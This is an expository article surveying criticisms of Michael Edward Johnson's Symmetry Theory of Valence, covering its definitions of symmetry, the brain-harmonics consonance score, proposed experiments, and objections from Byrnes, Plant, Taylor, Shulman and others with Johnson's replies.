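# Criticisms of Michael Edward Johnson's Symmetry Theory of Valence and his replies

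## What the theory claims and predicts

The Symmetry Theory of Valence (STV) is a hypothesis about what gives an experience its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson proposed it in 2016 in a short book, *Principia Qualia*. He suggests that if someone could write down an exact mathematical description of an experience, the experience's pleasantness would consist in the symmetry of that description. Critics object that he has not defined the symmetry he has in mind, that nothing connects it with behaviour or the workings of the brain, and that no experiment supports the theory. He has answered them mostly in forum threads.

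Johnson co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. *Why We Need to Study Consciousness*, a Scientific American article by a former QRI intern, describes the institute as a San Francisco research nonprofit whose two core assumptions are that experience has a mathematical structure and that researchers can measure valence objectively. Andrés Gómez Emilsson devised QRI's method for finding consonance in brain scans. *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism*, from Closer to Truth, lists him as the institute's president and director of research. Johnson later left QRI, and in 2023 he published the paper *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*. *PrincipiaQualia*, QRI's summary of the book, describes the paper as mainly an abridgement.

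### From an experience to its symmetry

Johnson began his theory because he was dissatisfied with how neuroscience explained pleasure. Some researchers explain pleasure by what it does, either reinforcing learning or setting how boldly an animal explores, but these accounts have exceptions. Wanting and liking seem to be separate processes in the brain and can occur separately, as when an addict craves a drug but barely enjoys it. Researchers also know that some brain regions contribute more to pleasure than others, but not what makes a region a "pleasure centre". Johnson concluded that a satisfactory account would look like an equation and would hold for every conscious system, human or not.

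He found a model for such an account in Integrated Information Theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Tononi tries to derive, from a system's causal structure, a mathematical object that captures exactly what it is like to be that system. Johnson considers IIT's mathematics flawed but its goal correct. STV adopts only the goal, so an error in Tononi's formulas does not refute it. But without correct formulas, STV has no mathematical object to analyze. Johnson wrote in 2016 that no validated object of this kind existed for any system, including real brains.

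The argument of *Principia Qualia* then rests on three principles.

1. For every experience there exists, in principle, a mathematical object isomorphic to it. The features of the experience and the relations among them all have counterparts in the object. Johnson calls this qualia formalism.
2. The object has a good deal of structure. It has a topology and perhaps a geometry, so that one could speak of distances within it.
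3. Valence is real. Some experiences do feel better than others, and in principle one could attach a value to the difference.

If all three hold, the object leaves out nothing about the experience, so two experiences that differ in valence must have objects that differ in some corresponding way. QRI calls this conclusion valence structuralism and presents STV as a special case of it in *What Makes Tinnitus, Depression, and the Sound of the Bay Area Rapid Transit…*, a post on the blog Qualia Computing. A reader could accept valence structuralism and still think that Johnson picked the wrong property.

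Johnson defends the principles by asking what would follow if each were false. If formalism were false, there would be no formal knowledge of consciousness to find, which he thinks the history of science makes unlikely. If valence realism were false, nobody could say much about ethics with confidence, and people clearly act as if some experiences were better than others. The second defence is rather weak, because people's choices show only that they rank experiences, which they could do even if pleasantness were a mix of several things with no single measure.

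Johnson arrives at symmetry by looking for a mathematical property that resembles valence. Valence seems to belong to an experience as a whole, to be simple, to have no parts, and to matter a great deal to whoever has the experience. He also takes hints from other fields, including music. Music gives far more pleasure than its usefulness for survival would suggest, and a little dissonance can abruptly spoil it. Infants of two and four months already seem to prefer consonant sounds, and two favourite songs played at once feel worse than either alone. Johnson grants that these hints do not allow a formal deduction, and he offers symmetry as the hypothesis they suggest.

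In 2018, a reader signing as Sam objected in a comment on the online extract that symmetry and consonance might often trigger pleasure without being pleasure. Sam added that nausea and rage can turn euphoric when a person stops suppressing them. The evidence from music can't settle whether consonance causes pleasure or constitutes it, because it would look the same in either case. Only the three principles favor the view that pleasure is identical to some property, and they don't specify that the property is symmetry.

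### What symmetry means here

In mathematics, a symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. A rectangle with unequal sides has two rotational symmetries, a half turn and a full turn (which is the same as doing nothing). A square has four, because quarter turns also work, and a circle has infinitely many, because it can turn through any angle. An object's symmetry group is the set of all its symmetries, including reflections. The rectangle's group has four members and the square's has eight.

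Johnson's 2023 paper, as the Qualia Research Institute quotes it, uses the size of the symmetry group as STV's standard measure of symmetry. The transformations in this group act on the mathematical object that represents the whole experience, and that object need not resemble a picture of anything. Johnson concedes in the paper that calculating the group's size may not be feasible for the foreseeable future, and critics dispute whether this or any other measure he has mentioned is adequate.

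Johnson assigns positive valence to symmetry, negative valence to antisymmetry, and neutral valence to asymmetry, where there is no pattern either way. Unpleasant experiences are therefore not simply the lowest on this scale. His examples of the three are a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise, respectively.

STV concerns the symmetry of the experience, not of the stimulus that produces it. In *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, a 2021 post on Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson cautions that liking symmetrical shapes does not show that symmetry is at the root of valence, and that liking symphonies does not make harmony inherently pleasant. A perfectly regular pattern can bore the person looking at it, and he treats boredom as a mechanism that adds antisymmetry and keeps the brain from getting stuck. This distinction makes STV hard to refute with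 examples of boring symmetrical patterns. It also weakens the support from music, because a pleasant chord supports the theory only if it makes the experience itself more symmetrical.

Johnson thinks any sane moral theory requires an understanding of valence, but he does not present STV as a complete ethics. He says that research on valence "by itself won't solve issues of ethics". Gómez Emilsson similarly lists feeling good, being productive and being ethical as things that make an experience valuable, and sets out to measure only the first.

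### The core claim and the brain proxy

STV has two layers, and much of the argument about it depends on which layer is meant. The core claim is that the pleasantness of an experience is identical to the symmetry of the mathematical object that represents it. *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, the Qualia Research Institute's own statement of the theory, presents this as a law of nature that holds for all conscious systems without exception. The second layer, the brain proxy, is the looser assumption that consonance in brain activity indicates that symmetry. Johnson (2019), in *Taking Monism Seriously*, makes the same distinction when he calls STV "an information-theoretic definition of what pleasure is" and describes the institute's brain-scan score as a way of applying it.

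In the institute's notation, D is brain-imaging data and S is the mathematical object for a moment of experience. A function C turns D into S, and an interpreter I is used to read properties such as valence off S. STV's core claim concerns only the last step, and holds that the valence read off S corresponds to the symmetry of S. Nobody has worked out C. The institute also admits that, for any C and I, infinitely many other pairs would give the same readings through different objects, so STV would be ill-defined if the choice of S were arbitrary. It prefers the object that requires the least transformation of the physical description, and Johnson has suggested that the right choice may become trivial once researchers know which physical processes are conscious.

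Johnson did not have C, so in 2016 he made two assumptions that would let testing begin. He supposed that symmetry shows up at nearly every place and scale in the object, so that a crude measurement of one part of the brain would be enough. He also supposed that symmetry in large-scale brain activity roughly implies symmetry in the object, and vice versa. He called these assumptions "fairly modest". Nobody has found C, so the second assumption is a guess about what C does, and any brain experiment tests it together with the core claim. If pleasure turned out to have nothing to do with consonance in the brain, Johnson could drop the second assumption and keep the core claim.

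### Scoring the harmonics of the brain

The proxy became a definite procedure in 2017, after Gómez Emilsson heard the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy present her work on connectome-specific harmonic waves (CSHW). The connectome is the brain's wiring. Atasoy's method starts from a scan that maps it, and from the map she computes the patterns in which that network would naturally resonate, much as a drumhead of a given shape has its own set of vibrations. Some of these harmonics vary slowly from one end of the brain to the other; others alternate over short distances. She then writes the activity in a functional MRI recording, at time t, as a weighted sum:

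activity(t) ≈ a₁(t)ψ₁ + a₂(t)ψ₂ + a₃(t)ψ₃ + …

Each ψ is one harmonic, and the size of its coefficient a gives the harmonic's strength, or power, at that moment. The result is a list of harmonics with their power, much like working out from the sound of a piano chord which keys were pressed and how hard.

Gómez Emilsson's *Quantifying Bliss* proposed turning such a list into a Consonance Dissonance Noise Signature (CDNS). Activity that the harmonics cannot explain counts as noise. Each pair of harmonics gets a dissonance score based on whether the two lie within a "critical band" of each other, the power of the weaker one, and the beats between them. Consonance is what remains after subtracting the total dissonance from all the interactions that could have existed. The full signature consists of three spectra, which show the frequencies at which consonance, dissonance and noise occur.

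A toy example with three musical notes, not real brain data, can illustrate the rule: C (261.6 Hz) has power 4, C sharp (277.2 Hz) has power 1 and G (392.0 Hz) has power 2. In hearing, the critical band in this range is roughly 100 Hz wide. To keep the sums simple, each pair contributes the power of its weaker note, and beats are left out.

| Pair | Gap in Hz | Power of weaker note | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
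| C and C sharp | 15.6 | 1 | Dissonance |
| C and G | 130.4 | 2 | Consonance |
| C sharp and G | 114.8 | 1 | Consonance |

The total is 4, of which 1 is dissonance and 3 is consonance. If the C sharp's power rises to 4, the pairs contribute 4, 2 and 2. Dissonance then makes up half of the total, so the state should feel worse.

This rule counts any two harmonics as consonant if they lie far enough apart. Replacing the G with a tone of 401.7 Hz, which forms no simple ratio with the C, does not change the score. Yet Gómez Emilsson justifies the method by saying that harmony is "symmetry over time", and a combination of tones repeats regularly in time only when their frequencies form simple ratios. The score measures the absence of interference, which differs from symmetry in the mathematical sense. He also applies the ear's critical band to the brain's harmonics without giving a measurement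 of its width there, writing only that a window of peak dissonance is likely to exist.

The procedure yields definite predictions. Power in the consonant part of the signature should rise with euphoria, power in the dissonant part with suffering, and noise with flat, foggy moods. MDMA should produce strong consonance at high frequencies with little dissonance or noise. SSRI antidepressants should lower both consonance and dissonance and add noise, which would explain the emotional blunting that some patients report. A map of brain states based on the similarity of their signatures should resemble a map based on people's reports of their emotions. After hearing that Atasoy had reported a correlation between pleasant states and high-frequency harmonics, Gómez Emilsson said that STV could have predicted it, but the pairwise rule does not favour high frequencies over low ones.

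### The proposed experiments

Johnson set out three tests in *Principia Qualia*, before CDNS existed. The simplest concerns compressibility, or how short a description of a brain state can be without losing information. Symmetry brings redundancy, so if the theory is right, the more pleasant of two equally conscious states should compress further. A positive result would be suggestive at most, because data can be redundant without being symmetric.

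His second test uses transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic coil against the head drives activity in the brain. Johnson predicted that low-power stimulation of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, would feel much better at harmonic frequencies (1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 Hz and so on up to 148) than at slightly mistuned ones (1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and so on). He chose this design because people already know that consonant sounds are pleasant, whereas a result from a rhythm that bypasses the ears would be new. The harmonic pattern repeats every second and the mistuned one only every hundred seconds, so they differ sharply in symmetry over time. But no frequency moves by more than 0.07 Hz, so the critical-band rule, applied to the stimulation itself, would give the two patterns almost the same score. The test of 2016 and the score of 2017 therefore use different ideas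 of dissonance. The test would also be hard to carry out, because ordinary coils act mainly on the cortex near the skull, and Johnson expected to need custom hardware.

He therefore suggested a cheaper test, which would use a commercial in-ear device from the company Nervana to stimulate the vagus nerve in time with music. Harmonious music with synchronised stimulation should feel best. The same music should feel less good with a simple unsynchronised pattern or with stimulation matched to different music, and worse still with a dissonant pattern. Dissonant noise with dissonant stimulation should feel awful, though most people would expect that without the theory. The useful comparisons keep the music fixed and change only the stimulation. Even in those, synchronised stimulation could feel best simply because it masks discomfort, which is why the company says it synchronises the pulses. Johnson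 has since said that his 2023 paper proposes better empirical tests, with narrower aims.

Gómez Emilsson later described an experiment that would test STV more directly against competing theories. Johnson holds that pleasure centres produce pleasure by acting as "tuning knobs" for harmony across the brain. If so, a person should feel good when large-scale harmony is induced from outside while the pleasure centres are inhibited, but not when the pleasure centres are activated while something blocks the harmony. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Some theories tie valence to prediction error, the mismatch between what a brain expects and what it gets, but Gómez Emilsson expects that prediction error and unpleasantness could also occur separately in a damaged or unusual brain.

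Johnson does not allow this separation, because his core claim is that valence and the symmetry of the mathematical object are the same thing. The experiment therefore tests the proxy. If the pleasure centres are tuning knobs, switching them off might also remove the harmony. If the person then felt nothing, the lack of feeling would count against STV only if a trustworthy measure showed that the harmony was still there.

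## Whether symmetry has been defined

In 2021 Johnson's *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* called STV the world's first "crisp formalism" for pain and pleasure. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, objected to the phrase in an exchange with Johnson on the forum LessWrong. He expects the terms of a formalism to have precise, unambiguous definitions, and he could not find one for symmetry, only three candidates: the size of an object's symmetry group, its compressibility, and approximate methods for finding symmetry in graphs, which are networks of nodes and links.

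### Byrnes's three candidates

Byrnes knew of no symmetry of a brain except the trivial one of leaving it unchanged. Reflecting the brain front to back, for example, would swap the frontal and occipital lobes, which are wired differently. He knew of none for an experience either. As a joke, he suggested that a mind consumed by the thought of cucumber sandwiches might be symmetric under a swap of the concepts of rain and snow. On that reading, swapping any two ideas absent from an experience would count as a symmetry, so an experience would gain symmetry just by leaving ideas out.

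Byrnes had a different complaint about compressibility. Brains store information redundantly, as hard drives do, so that the death of one neuron does not erase a person's name. Byrnes saw no link between this redundancy and feeling good. If Johnson meant that the experience itself is compressible, Byrnes countered that when his toe hurts so much that he can think of nothing else, the experience contains very little information but is still unpleasant.

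The toe example is a bigger problem than Johnson acknowledged in his reply. He classes unpleasant experiences as antisymmetric, but antisymmetry is also a kind of order. A symmetric function has the same value at x and at −x, while an antisymmetric one has opposite values. In both cases half of the curve is enough to reconstruct the rest, so the two compress about equally well. Johnson's case for STV, as the Qualia Research Institute summarizes it, includes the observation that extreme experiences tend to contain little information, whether they are very good or very bad. Compressibility might then be a way to distinguish intense experiences from bland ones, but not very good experiences from very bad ones.

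Measuring valence by the size of a symmetry group also leaves no number to represent suffering. Doing nothing always counts as a symmetry, so the smallest group has one member. Asymmetric objects have a group of this size, and Johnson treats asymmetry as neutral. In *Principia Qualia* he wrote that antisymmetry could be formalized too, but he left out the details because he worried that a formula for negative valence might be dangerous knowledge.

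Byrnes asked why Johnson brought up graphs if the space of experiences is not a graph. Johnson answered that nobody knows what kind of space it is. He said Tononi's theory suggests a vector space, but a graph is "a little safer" because it assumes less structure. However, a count based on the graph can include symmetries that the full object lacks. The four corners of a rectangle with unequal sides, for example, have 4 symmetries if lengths matter, 8 if only the links between neighbouring corners matter, and 24 if even the links are ignored.

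Johnson had also pointed to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's work on "computational harmony". Byrnes understood this as a network settling into a configuration whose parts agree. He argued that its opposite is closer to confusion than to suffering. For example, nobody can picture a stationary falling rock, because the parts of the image contradict each other, but Byrnes found it fun to try. Johnson thought this reasonable and said he would need to consider how Smolensky's work fits with brain harmonics.

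### Measures that disagree

The candidate definitions can also rank the same objects differently. A ring of six identical nodes has 12 symmetries, because it can turn to six positions and each has a mirror image. Six nodes with no links have 720, because any rearrangement leaves the network unchanged. Both take only a few words to describe, so compressibility hardly distinguishes them. For a row of digits, the only transformation to try is reversing it.

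| Object | Symmetries | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six nodes | 12 | A few words |
| Six unconnected nodes | 720 | A few words |
| First two million digits of pi | 1, as far as anyone can see | A short program |
| A million random digits followed by their mirror image | 2 | About a million digits |

The mirrored digits rank above pi by group size but far below it by compressibility. If the two rows represented experiences, the theory's prediction of which felt better would depend on the measure chosen. Johnson wrote in 2016 that experimenters need not worry too much about the exact "flavor" of symmetry they measure. That is safe only if the measures agree on the objects that represent experiences, and nobody has such an object to check.

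Group size is also very sensitive to small changes. A square has 8 symmetries, but if one corner moves slightly in an arbitrary direction, only the trivial one remains. Pleasantness would presumably not drop so sharply after such a small change. The institute notes a similar problem with music in its summary. Two tones in the ratio 3:2 sound consonant, and so do two in the ratio 3001:2001, even though the second ratio is not simple. Researchers have therefore developed measures of consonance that change smoothly. Johnson's 2023 paper suggests cost functions as an alternative to group size. These might account for near-symmetry, but he would have to specify the cost.

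The same paper admits that it is unclear how group size behaves in large objects. Adding nodes tends to destroy symmetries, because one misplaced point is enough to break them, but it also tends to add dimensions, which allows many more transformations. Johnson does not know which effect is stronger in an object as complicated as a human experience. If the object is continuous, counting symmetries may not work. A circle and a sphere both have infinitely many, so mathematicians compare their symmetry groups by dimension instead, which is 1 for the circle's group and 3 for the sphere's.

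### A dependent formalism

Johnson replied to Byrnes that STV is one piece of a future theory of consciousness, and that he had left some details open so that it would fit whatever theory emerges. He argued that once researchers know the space in which experiences exist and have worked examples, it should be obvious which measure to use, and he guessed that the measure would come directly from physics. STV would then have no adjustable parts. He conceded that STV is for now a "dependent formalism" and that what it depends on does not yet exist.

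He is partly right. Once a mathematician knows an object's exact structure, the transformations that preserve it are settled. But knowing the structure does not determine how to turn those transformations into a score. Tasoff (2023), in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, reports on philosophers who tried to compare how much structure scientific theories have by looking at the symmetries of their mathematics. Even though they knew the mathematics, they came to doubt that symmetry could measure structure. One difficulty, Tasoff explains, is that all asymmetric ink blots have the same symmetry group, even if some are far messier than others. If valence depended on group size alone, every experience without an exact symmetry would feel equally good.

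Johnson chose group size from Byrnes's candidates in his 2023 paper, but he did not give an example of a nontrivial symmetry of an experience, which Byrnes had asked for.

The Qualia Research Institute's later notation shows where symmetry enters the theory, but the institute names no measure of symmetry. It does not expect plausible candidates for S, the object that represents an experience, to differ dramatically in how symmetric they are. It gives no argument for this, and the rectangle is a small counterexample, since its number of symmetries rises from 4 to 24 as structure is dropped. The institute adds that applications of STV usually assume that symmetry in a sensory input, such as music, leads to symmetry in S. That is a large assumption, given Gómez Emilsson's warning against confusing the stimulus with the experience.

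The preprint *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, which concerns the qualities of experience in general and not pleasantness, starts from a symmetry group acting on the possible states of a neural network. Johnson has not yet identified the space on which STV's symmetries act.

### Plant's three questions

The philosopher Michael Plant, who works on measuring happiness at the Happier Lives Institute, raised a more basic problem in the EA Forum comments on the primer. He could not tell which question STV was meant to answer. Johnson had opened by asking what suffering is, and then discussed Buddhist and Aristotelian accounts of what causes it. Plant thought the meaning of the word was clear. He took valence to be how good or bad a person feels, and suffering to be feeling bad overall. In his view, finding the brain states that go with valence is a different project, and so is representing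 experiences mathematically.

Johnson replied that he wants to describe pain and pleasure as rigorously as physicists describe photons, quarks and fields. Valence is subjective, he said, but it follows patterns that can be described formally. He was looking for what philosophers call a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. Plant's definition does not identify such a category, and does not need to if none exists. Byrnes suspected that pleasure is a learned concept with social associations, which need not match any one kind of process in the brain. Johnson called this disagreement one of the most interesting questions in the universe.

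Plant also asked why the project was worth doing. Economists and psychologists already ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and his institute can use such answers to compare cash transfers with psychotherapy. He thought brain scans would take a long time to settle the matter. Johnson agreed that STV would supplement surveys, not replace them. He hoped it would help measure suffering that patients find hard to describe, such as some nerve pain, and lead to better treatments. He added that Faraday and Maxwell probably did not foresee the iPhone. Another participant mentioned animals and artificial minds, which cannot fill in a questionnaire reliably or at all. A formula would be most useful in those cases, but its definition would have to be exact because nobody could check it against a reliable report.

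Plant's third complaint was about vocabulary. He listed about a dozen terms that he could not follow, among them symmetry, harmony and dissonance, and he did not know what it could mean to represent consciousness as a mathematical shape. Johnson first sent him to the institute's glossary. After another commenter pointed out that it did not define those terms, he explained them one by one:

- **Symmetry** is "change without change", a phrase he took from the physicist Frank Wilczek.
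- **Harmony** points in more or less the same direction, but he prefers to speak of symmetry because harmony is not a crisp word.
- **Dissonance** is a combination of frequencies that interact a great deal but have few patterns in common, such as C and C sharp played together.
- **A mathematical shape** is an "overly-fancy" way of saying that consciousness can be described exactly, as the speed of light, the UK tax rate and the waveform of an mp3 can.

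These answers make the primer easier to read, but they do not settle which symmetry matters. The speed of light is a single number, so the question of its symmetry does not arise. The mp3 is a better comparison, and it shows the difficulty, because the visible symmetry of a sound depends on how the sound is described. An endless pure tone written as air pressure over time is a repeating curve, so shifting it by one cycle leaves it unchanged. The same tone written as a list of frequencies, with their strengths and phases, is a single spike, which any sideways shift would move. Both descriptions are exact and contain the same information. In the same discussion, Johnson said that measuring consonance in complex waveforms appeared to be an unsolved problem.

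The analogy with physics has a similar gap. Johnson cites the mathematician Emmy Noether, who proved that continuous symmetries of physical laws correspond to conserved quantities. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws do not change over time. To use her theorem, a physicist must say which transformation leaves the laws unchanged. STV needs to rank objects by how much symmetry they have, and the theorem does not provide such a ranking.

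### Happy rocks

Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, reviewed *Principia Qualia* in 2023. She found much of it reasonable, including Johnson's breakdown of consciousness into eight problems, and thought it plausible that experience could be described mathematically. But she objected to the symmetry hypothesis, typing "NO PLEASE STOP" in her notes when she reached it.

Taylor's main objection was that Johnson skips the levels between physics and experience. She broadly accepts functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system, whatever the system is made of. On that view, explaining what a physical pattern feels like requires working up from physics through chemistry and neuroscience to psychology. If a theory instead uses physical symmetry as a stand-in for the symmetry of experience, it will tend to imply that highly symmetric things, such as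 uniform rocks, are happy.

Johnson could answer that STV applies only to conscious systems, and that a rock has no experience for a mathematical object to represent. This would protect the core claim, but determining which systems are conscious again requires the missing theory of consciousness. The brain proxy is more vulnerable to the objection because it uses physical symmetry as a stand-in for the symmetry of the mathematical object.

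In his published reply, Johnson addressed the missing levels but not the rocks. He said that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so a theory that starts from physics might extend to experience. But symmetry at one scale does not guarantee symmetry at another. A glass of still water looks the same throughout, though its molecules are in no regular order, and an irregular chip of salt has a regular arrangement of atoms inside. Someone would have to show that symmetry carries over between scales in brains.

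Taylor also thought maximizing symmetry would be bad. She values interestingness, which seems to her closer to complexity than to simplicity. She quoted Johnson's own awkward remark that if one applies his hypothesis to IIT and tries to maximize symmetry, Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, "drops very rapidly". The unconnected nodes in the table are an extreme case, with the most symmetries, but under IIT they would have no consciousness as a whole because they do not affect one another. Johnson replied that *Principia Qualia* does not propose filling the universe with pleasure. He said he had moved away from hedonic utilitarianism, which judges actions by the pleasure and pain they produce, and now believed in virtue ethics. His reply answers the charge about his aims but leaves open whether the most symmetric experience would be the best one to have or barely an experience at all.

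### Bliss in a dark room

Some meditators report experiences that are very simple and very pleasant. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, connected these reports to an old puzzle in *Jhanas and the Dark Room Problem* (2021). If the brain tries to minimize prediction error, a person should want to sit quietly in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual explanation for why people leave is that the brain "predicts" being well fed, so hunger registers as an error. Alexander passed on a different answer from Gómez Emilsson, that a dark room is wonderful for anyone who can pay full attention to it. Trained meditators do something similar when they enter jhana, a state of deep absorption and bliss. A metronome would be more blissful than a symphony for a listener who could concentrate on it, but most people need the symphony's complexity to hold their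 attention.

One reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that invoking inattentiveness only renames the puzzle, because Alexander had not explained where inattentiveness comes from, and it might simply be a built-in drive for new stimuli. Another described research in which people liked moderately predictable music best, very predictable music less, and very unpredictable music least. Gómez Emilsson can accommodate that result because his claim is about the regularity of the listener's inner state rather than of the music. But without a separate measure of that state, he could explain any listener's boredom by saying that the music's regularity had not carried over to it.

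In his letter to Alexander on Qualia Computing, he also distinguishes symmetry from compressibility. A short rule generates the prime numbers, but he does not expect people to find them beautiful, because the brain cannot build the pattern out of resonances. He proposes what amounts to a fourth candidate measure: how simply the brain could construct an experience from resonances. This would rule out pi as well as the primes. To answer Byrnes's toe example, he would have to show that an all-consuming pain is complicated to construct from resonances, even if it feels simple.

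Alexander returned to jhana in 2022, in *Nick Cammarata on Jhana*. Cammarata, then at OpenAI, described jhana as far better than sex, yet so little habit-forming that he often forgot it was available. Alexander thought ordinary models of reward could not explain this, and he remained interested in STV despite what he called "strong objections". Cammarata's reports count against equating pleasure with reinforcement. They are weaker evidence for symmetry, because jhana and the throbbing toe feel completely different even though both fill the mind with one simple thing.

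In *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?* (2025), Alexander suggested that valence might work like temperature. Just as cold is only the absence of heat, joy might be only the absence of suffering, with nirvana as absolute zero. He called it a "short hop" from there to STV, which he summarized as the idea that unpleasantness tracks irregularity or asymmetry in brain activity. Johnson, however, counts asymmetry as neutral, so brain activity as patternless as white noise would feel neutral on his scale but terrible on Alexander's.

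## How symmetry could produce suffering or affect behaviour

People try to end pain and prolong pleasure, and they can usually say which they feel. If pleasantness consists in symmetry, Johnson's theory has to explain why a burn makes an experience less symmetric and why the burned person then pulls away. Critics have pressed him for this explanation since he first published the theory.

### Shulman's programmable agent

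Johnson presented STV to the effective altruism movement in the 2016 forum post *principia qualia blueprint for a new cause area*. He wrote that he had defined pain and pleasure "in terms of identity, not just correlation". Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, replied that symmetry has no tight connection with perception, thought or behaviour, or in particular with liking, wanting or aversion.

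Shulman imagined an agent that learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to gain rewards. It smiles, avoids injuries, protects an injured limb and takes painkillers, which stop the injury from producing negative rewards. Shulman argued that, however Johnson measured symmetry, a programmer could make this agent seek out things that leave it more symmetric, less symmetric or neither. He also argued that reversing the sign of its rewards would not reliably reverse its symmetry, and that its symmetry could be changed drastically without a matching change in behaviour.

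Suppose the program stores the code 1001 after a reward and 1000 after an injury. Only 1001 reads the same backwards. The programmer can swap the two codes, along with the instructions that read them, and the agent will act as before. If the symmetry of the code were pleasantness, the agent would now find injuries pleasant but still run away from them.

Shulman asked whether STV predicts that such agents are extraordinarily hard to build, or that their behaviour and beliefs about their feelings would not match what they feel. Johnson thought that an agent that seeks suffering could hardly evolve, and that building one would be orders of magnitude harder than building a normal agent. He also said that a program on ordinary computer hardware probably has only small, fragmentary experiences. He therefore accepts the mismatch, at least for computers, since the agent would limp and take painkillers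 while feeling almost nothing.

Johnson's point about difficulty applies only to an agent that seeks suffering. STV also faces a problem if an agent's symmetry is unrelated to its rewards, and the swapped codes suggest that this is easy to arrange. Johnson could answer that the codes are not the mathematical object that represents the agent's experience, but nobody can derive that object to check this.

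Johnson's main answer is that evolution would link valence and behaviour. He expects evolved animals to use symmetry as an organizing principle, so he rejected Shulman's objection strongly for humans, fairly strongly for other evolved systems and only mildly for arbitrary systems. He called his position "valence orthogonality", after the AI safety thesis that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently. On this view, evolution usually ties an animal's behaviour to its valence, but neither directly causes the other.

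Natural selection can favour a property only through its effects. An abstract mathematical object has no effects, although symmetry in brain activity may well have some. The evolutionary answer therefore depends on the brain proxy or some other physical property. If Johnson dropped the proxy without replacing it, he would lose his explanation of why people avoid what hurts.

Shulman also objected to Johnson's account of boredom. *Principia Qualia* describes boredom as an "anti-wireheading" technology, where wireheading means directly stimulating one's own reward system. Johnson suggests that boredom may switch on when rewards rarely differ from what the brain expected. QRI's *Why we seek out pleasure* adds that coalitions of neurons "vote" with their firing, and that the brain keeps searching for actions, plans and surroundings that make its activity more symmetrical. Too much symmetry would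 make the brain stable and inclined to do nothing, so boredom gradually reduces it. Johnson calls this the Symmetry Theory of Homeostatic Regulation (STHR), and it could be true even if symmetry were not pleasure.

Shulman objected that the appeal to boredom makes the theory compatible with a poor correlation between symmetry and what people seek. The objection is fair as long as the trigger for boredom stays vague. If Johnson specified a particular rate of surprising rewards as the trigger, researchers could measure that rate separately and predict when a person would abandon a pleasant pattern.

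### Expander graphs and common sense

Shulman thought STV shared a flaw that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had exposed in IIT. IIT's measure of consciousness, Φ, depends on how hard it is to divide a system into two parts that work independently. One considers every division, measures how much each part's output depends on the other part's input, and finds the division where this dependence is weakest, adjusted for the parts' sizes.

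Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, found that a very simple system can score enormously well. It multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, and each number can take p values. For a suitable matrix,

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system holds. With n around 10¹⁴, this exceeds any plausible value for a human brain. CD and DVD players correct errors with closely related arithmetic. Expander graphs produce a similar effect with sparse wiring: each node has only a few links, but every large group of nodes has many links to the rest.

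Tononi accepted the conclusion and held that even a flat grid of XOR gates, circuits that output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson puts the Φ of a grid of n gates at about √n. An expander graph can reach roughly n, while a single line of gates stays near a small constant. With a million gates, Φ would be about a thousand for the grid and up to about a million for the expander graph.

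Shulman expected STV to go wrong in the same way with pleasure, assigning huge values to systems with none of pleasure's functions and tiny values to systems with all of them. Johnson replied that common sense is unreliable for judging such results. He quoted the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that common sense about metaphysics is inconsistent, so every ambitious theory must violate it somewhere. Johnson added that our ancestors gained nothing from correct intuitions about the consciousness of unfamiliar systems.

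Aaronson relies on common sense because he thinks experiments cannot detect consciousness from outside, which leaves agreement on the clear cases as "basically the only test available to us". Schwitzgebel's argument shows that one strange result does not necessarily refute a theory, but it gives no reason to accept any particular strange result. STV has an advantage over IIT here because Johnson can also test it in humans against their reports of how pleasant an experience is. But *Principia Qualia* weakens that test. It holds that people report their brain's computational states, while feelings come from the underlying physical states, and that an intervention could change one without the other.

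### An agent that maximizes its own suffering

A commenter named Samuel put a similar case to Johnson in the 2021 EA Forum discussion of *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence*. Samuel argued that, for any formal description of negative valence, someone could build a sort of "philosophical masochist", an agent that maximizes it yet behaves exactly like a human pursuing happiness. He concluded that nobody can define valence without reference to an agent's environment.

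Johnson agreed that such an agent was possible but called it "deeply computationally suboptimal", because it would have to maximize dissonance inside itself while seeking consonant patterns outside. He also called building it an AI-complete problem, meaning one as hard as creating general intelligence. But any machine that behaves exactly like a human is that hard to build, whatever it feels. Johnson needed to show that the internal dissonance makes the agent much harder to build or run, but he gave no calculation or example.

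Samuel's conclusion also goes too far. If pleasantness is symmetry, the masochist's behaviour is misleading, as an actor's can be. Readers of the thought experiment have to choose between trusting the formula and trusting the behaviour, and Johnson had not yet given those who trust behaviour a reason to trust the formula instead.

### Mario, the neuron and the spider's web

Steven Byrnes raised this problem at the start of his LessWrong exchange with Johnson, before turning to definitions. He expected a theory of suffering to be about computation. He reasoned that brains evolved to make calculations that help animals survive and reproduce, and that suffering is presumably part of those calculations because it changes decisions.

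Byrnes compared STV to a theory about the video game Super Mario, based on analysing the bits in the game's memory into waves. According to the theory, Mario is doing well when long waves dominate, as in 11110000, and badly when short ones do, as in 10101010. Byrnes allowed that this could turn out to be true, but said it would be "a random coincidence" and would explain nothing.

Johnson accepted the point for Mario but doubted that it applied to brains. If the brain is a "harmonic computer", he said, it may improve its state by gradient descent, taking small steps that each bring it closer to a goal. Its large-scale pattern would then show how well the brain was doing. That would make the pattern part of the computation, which is what Byrnes wanted, but Johnson did not describe how harmonics would carry out even a simple calculation.

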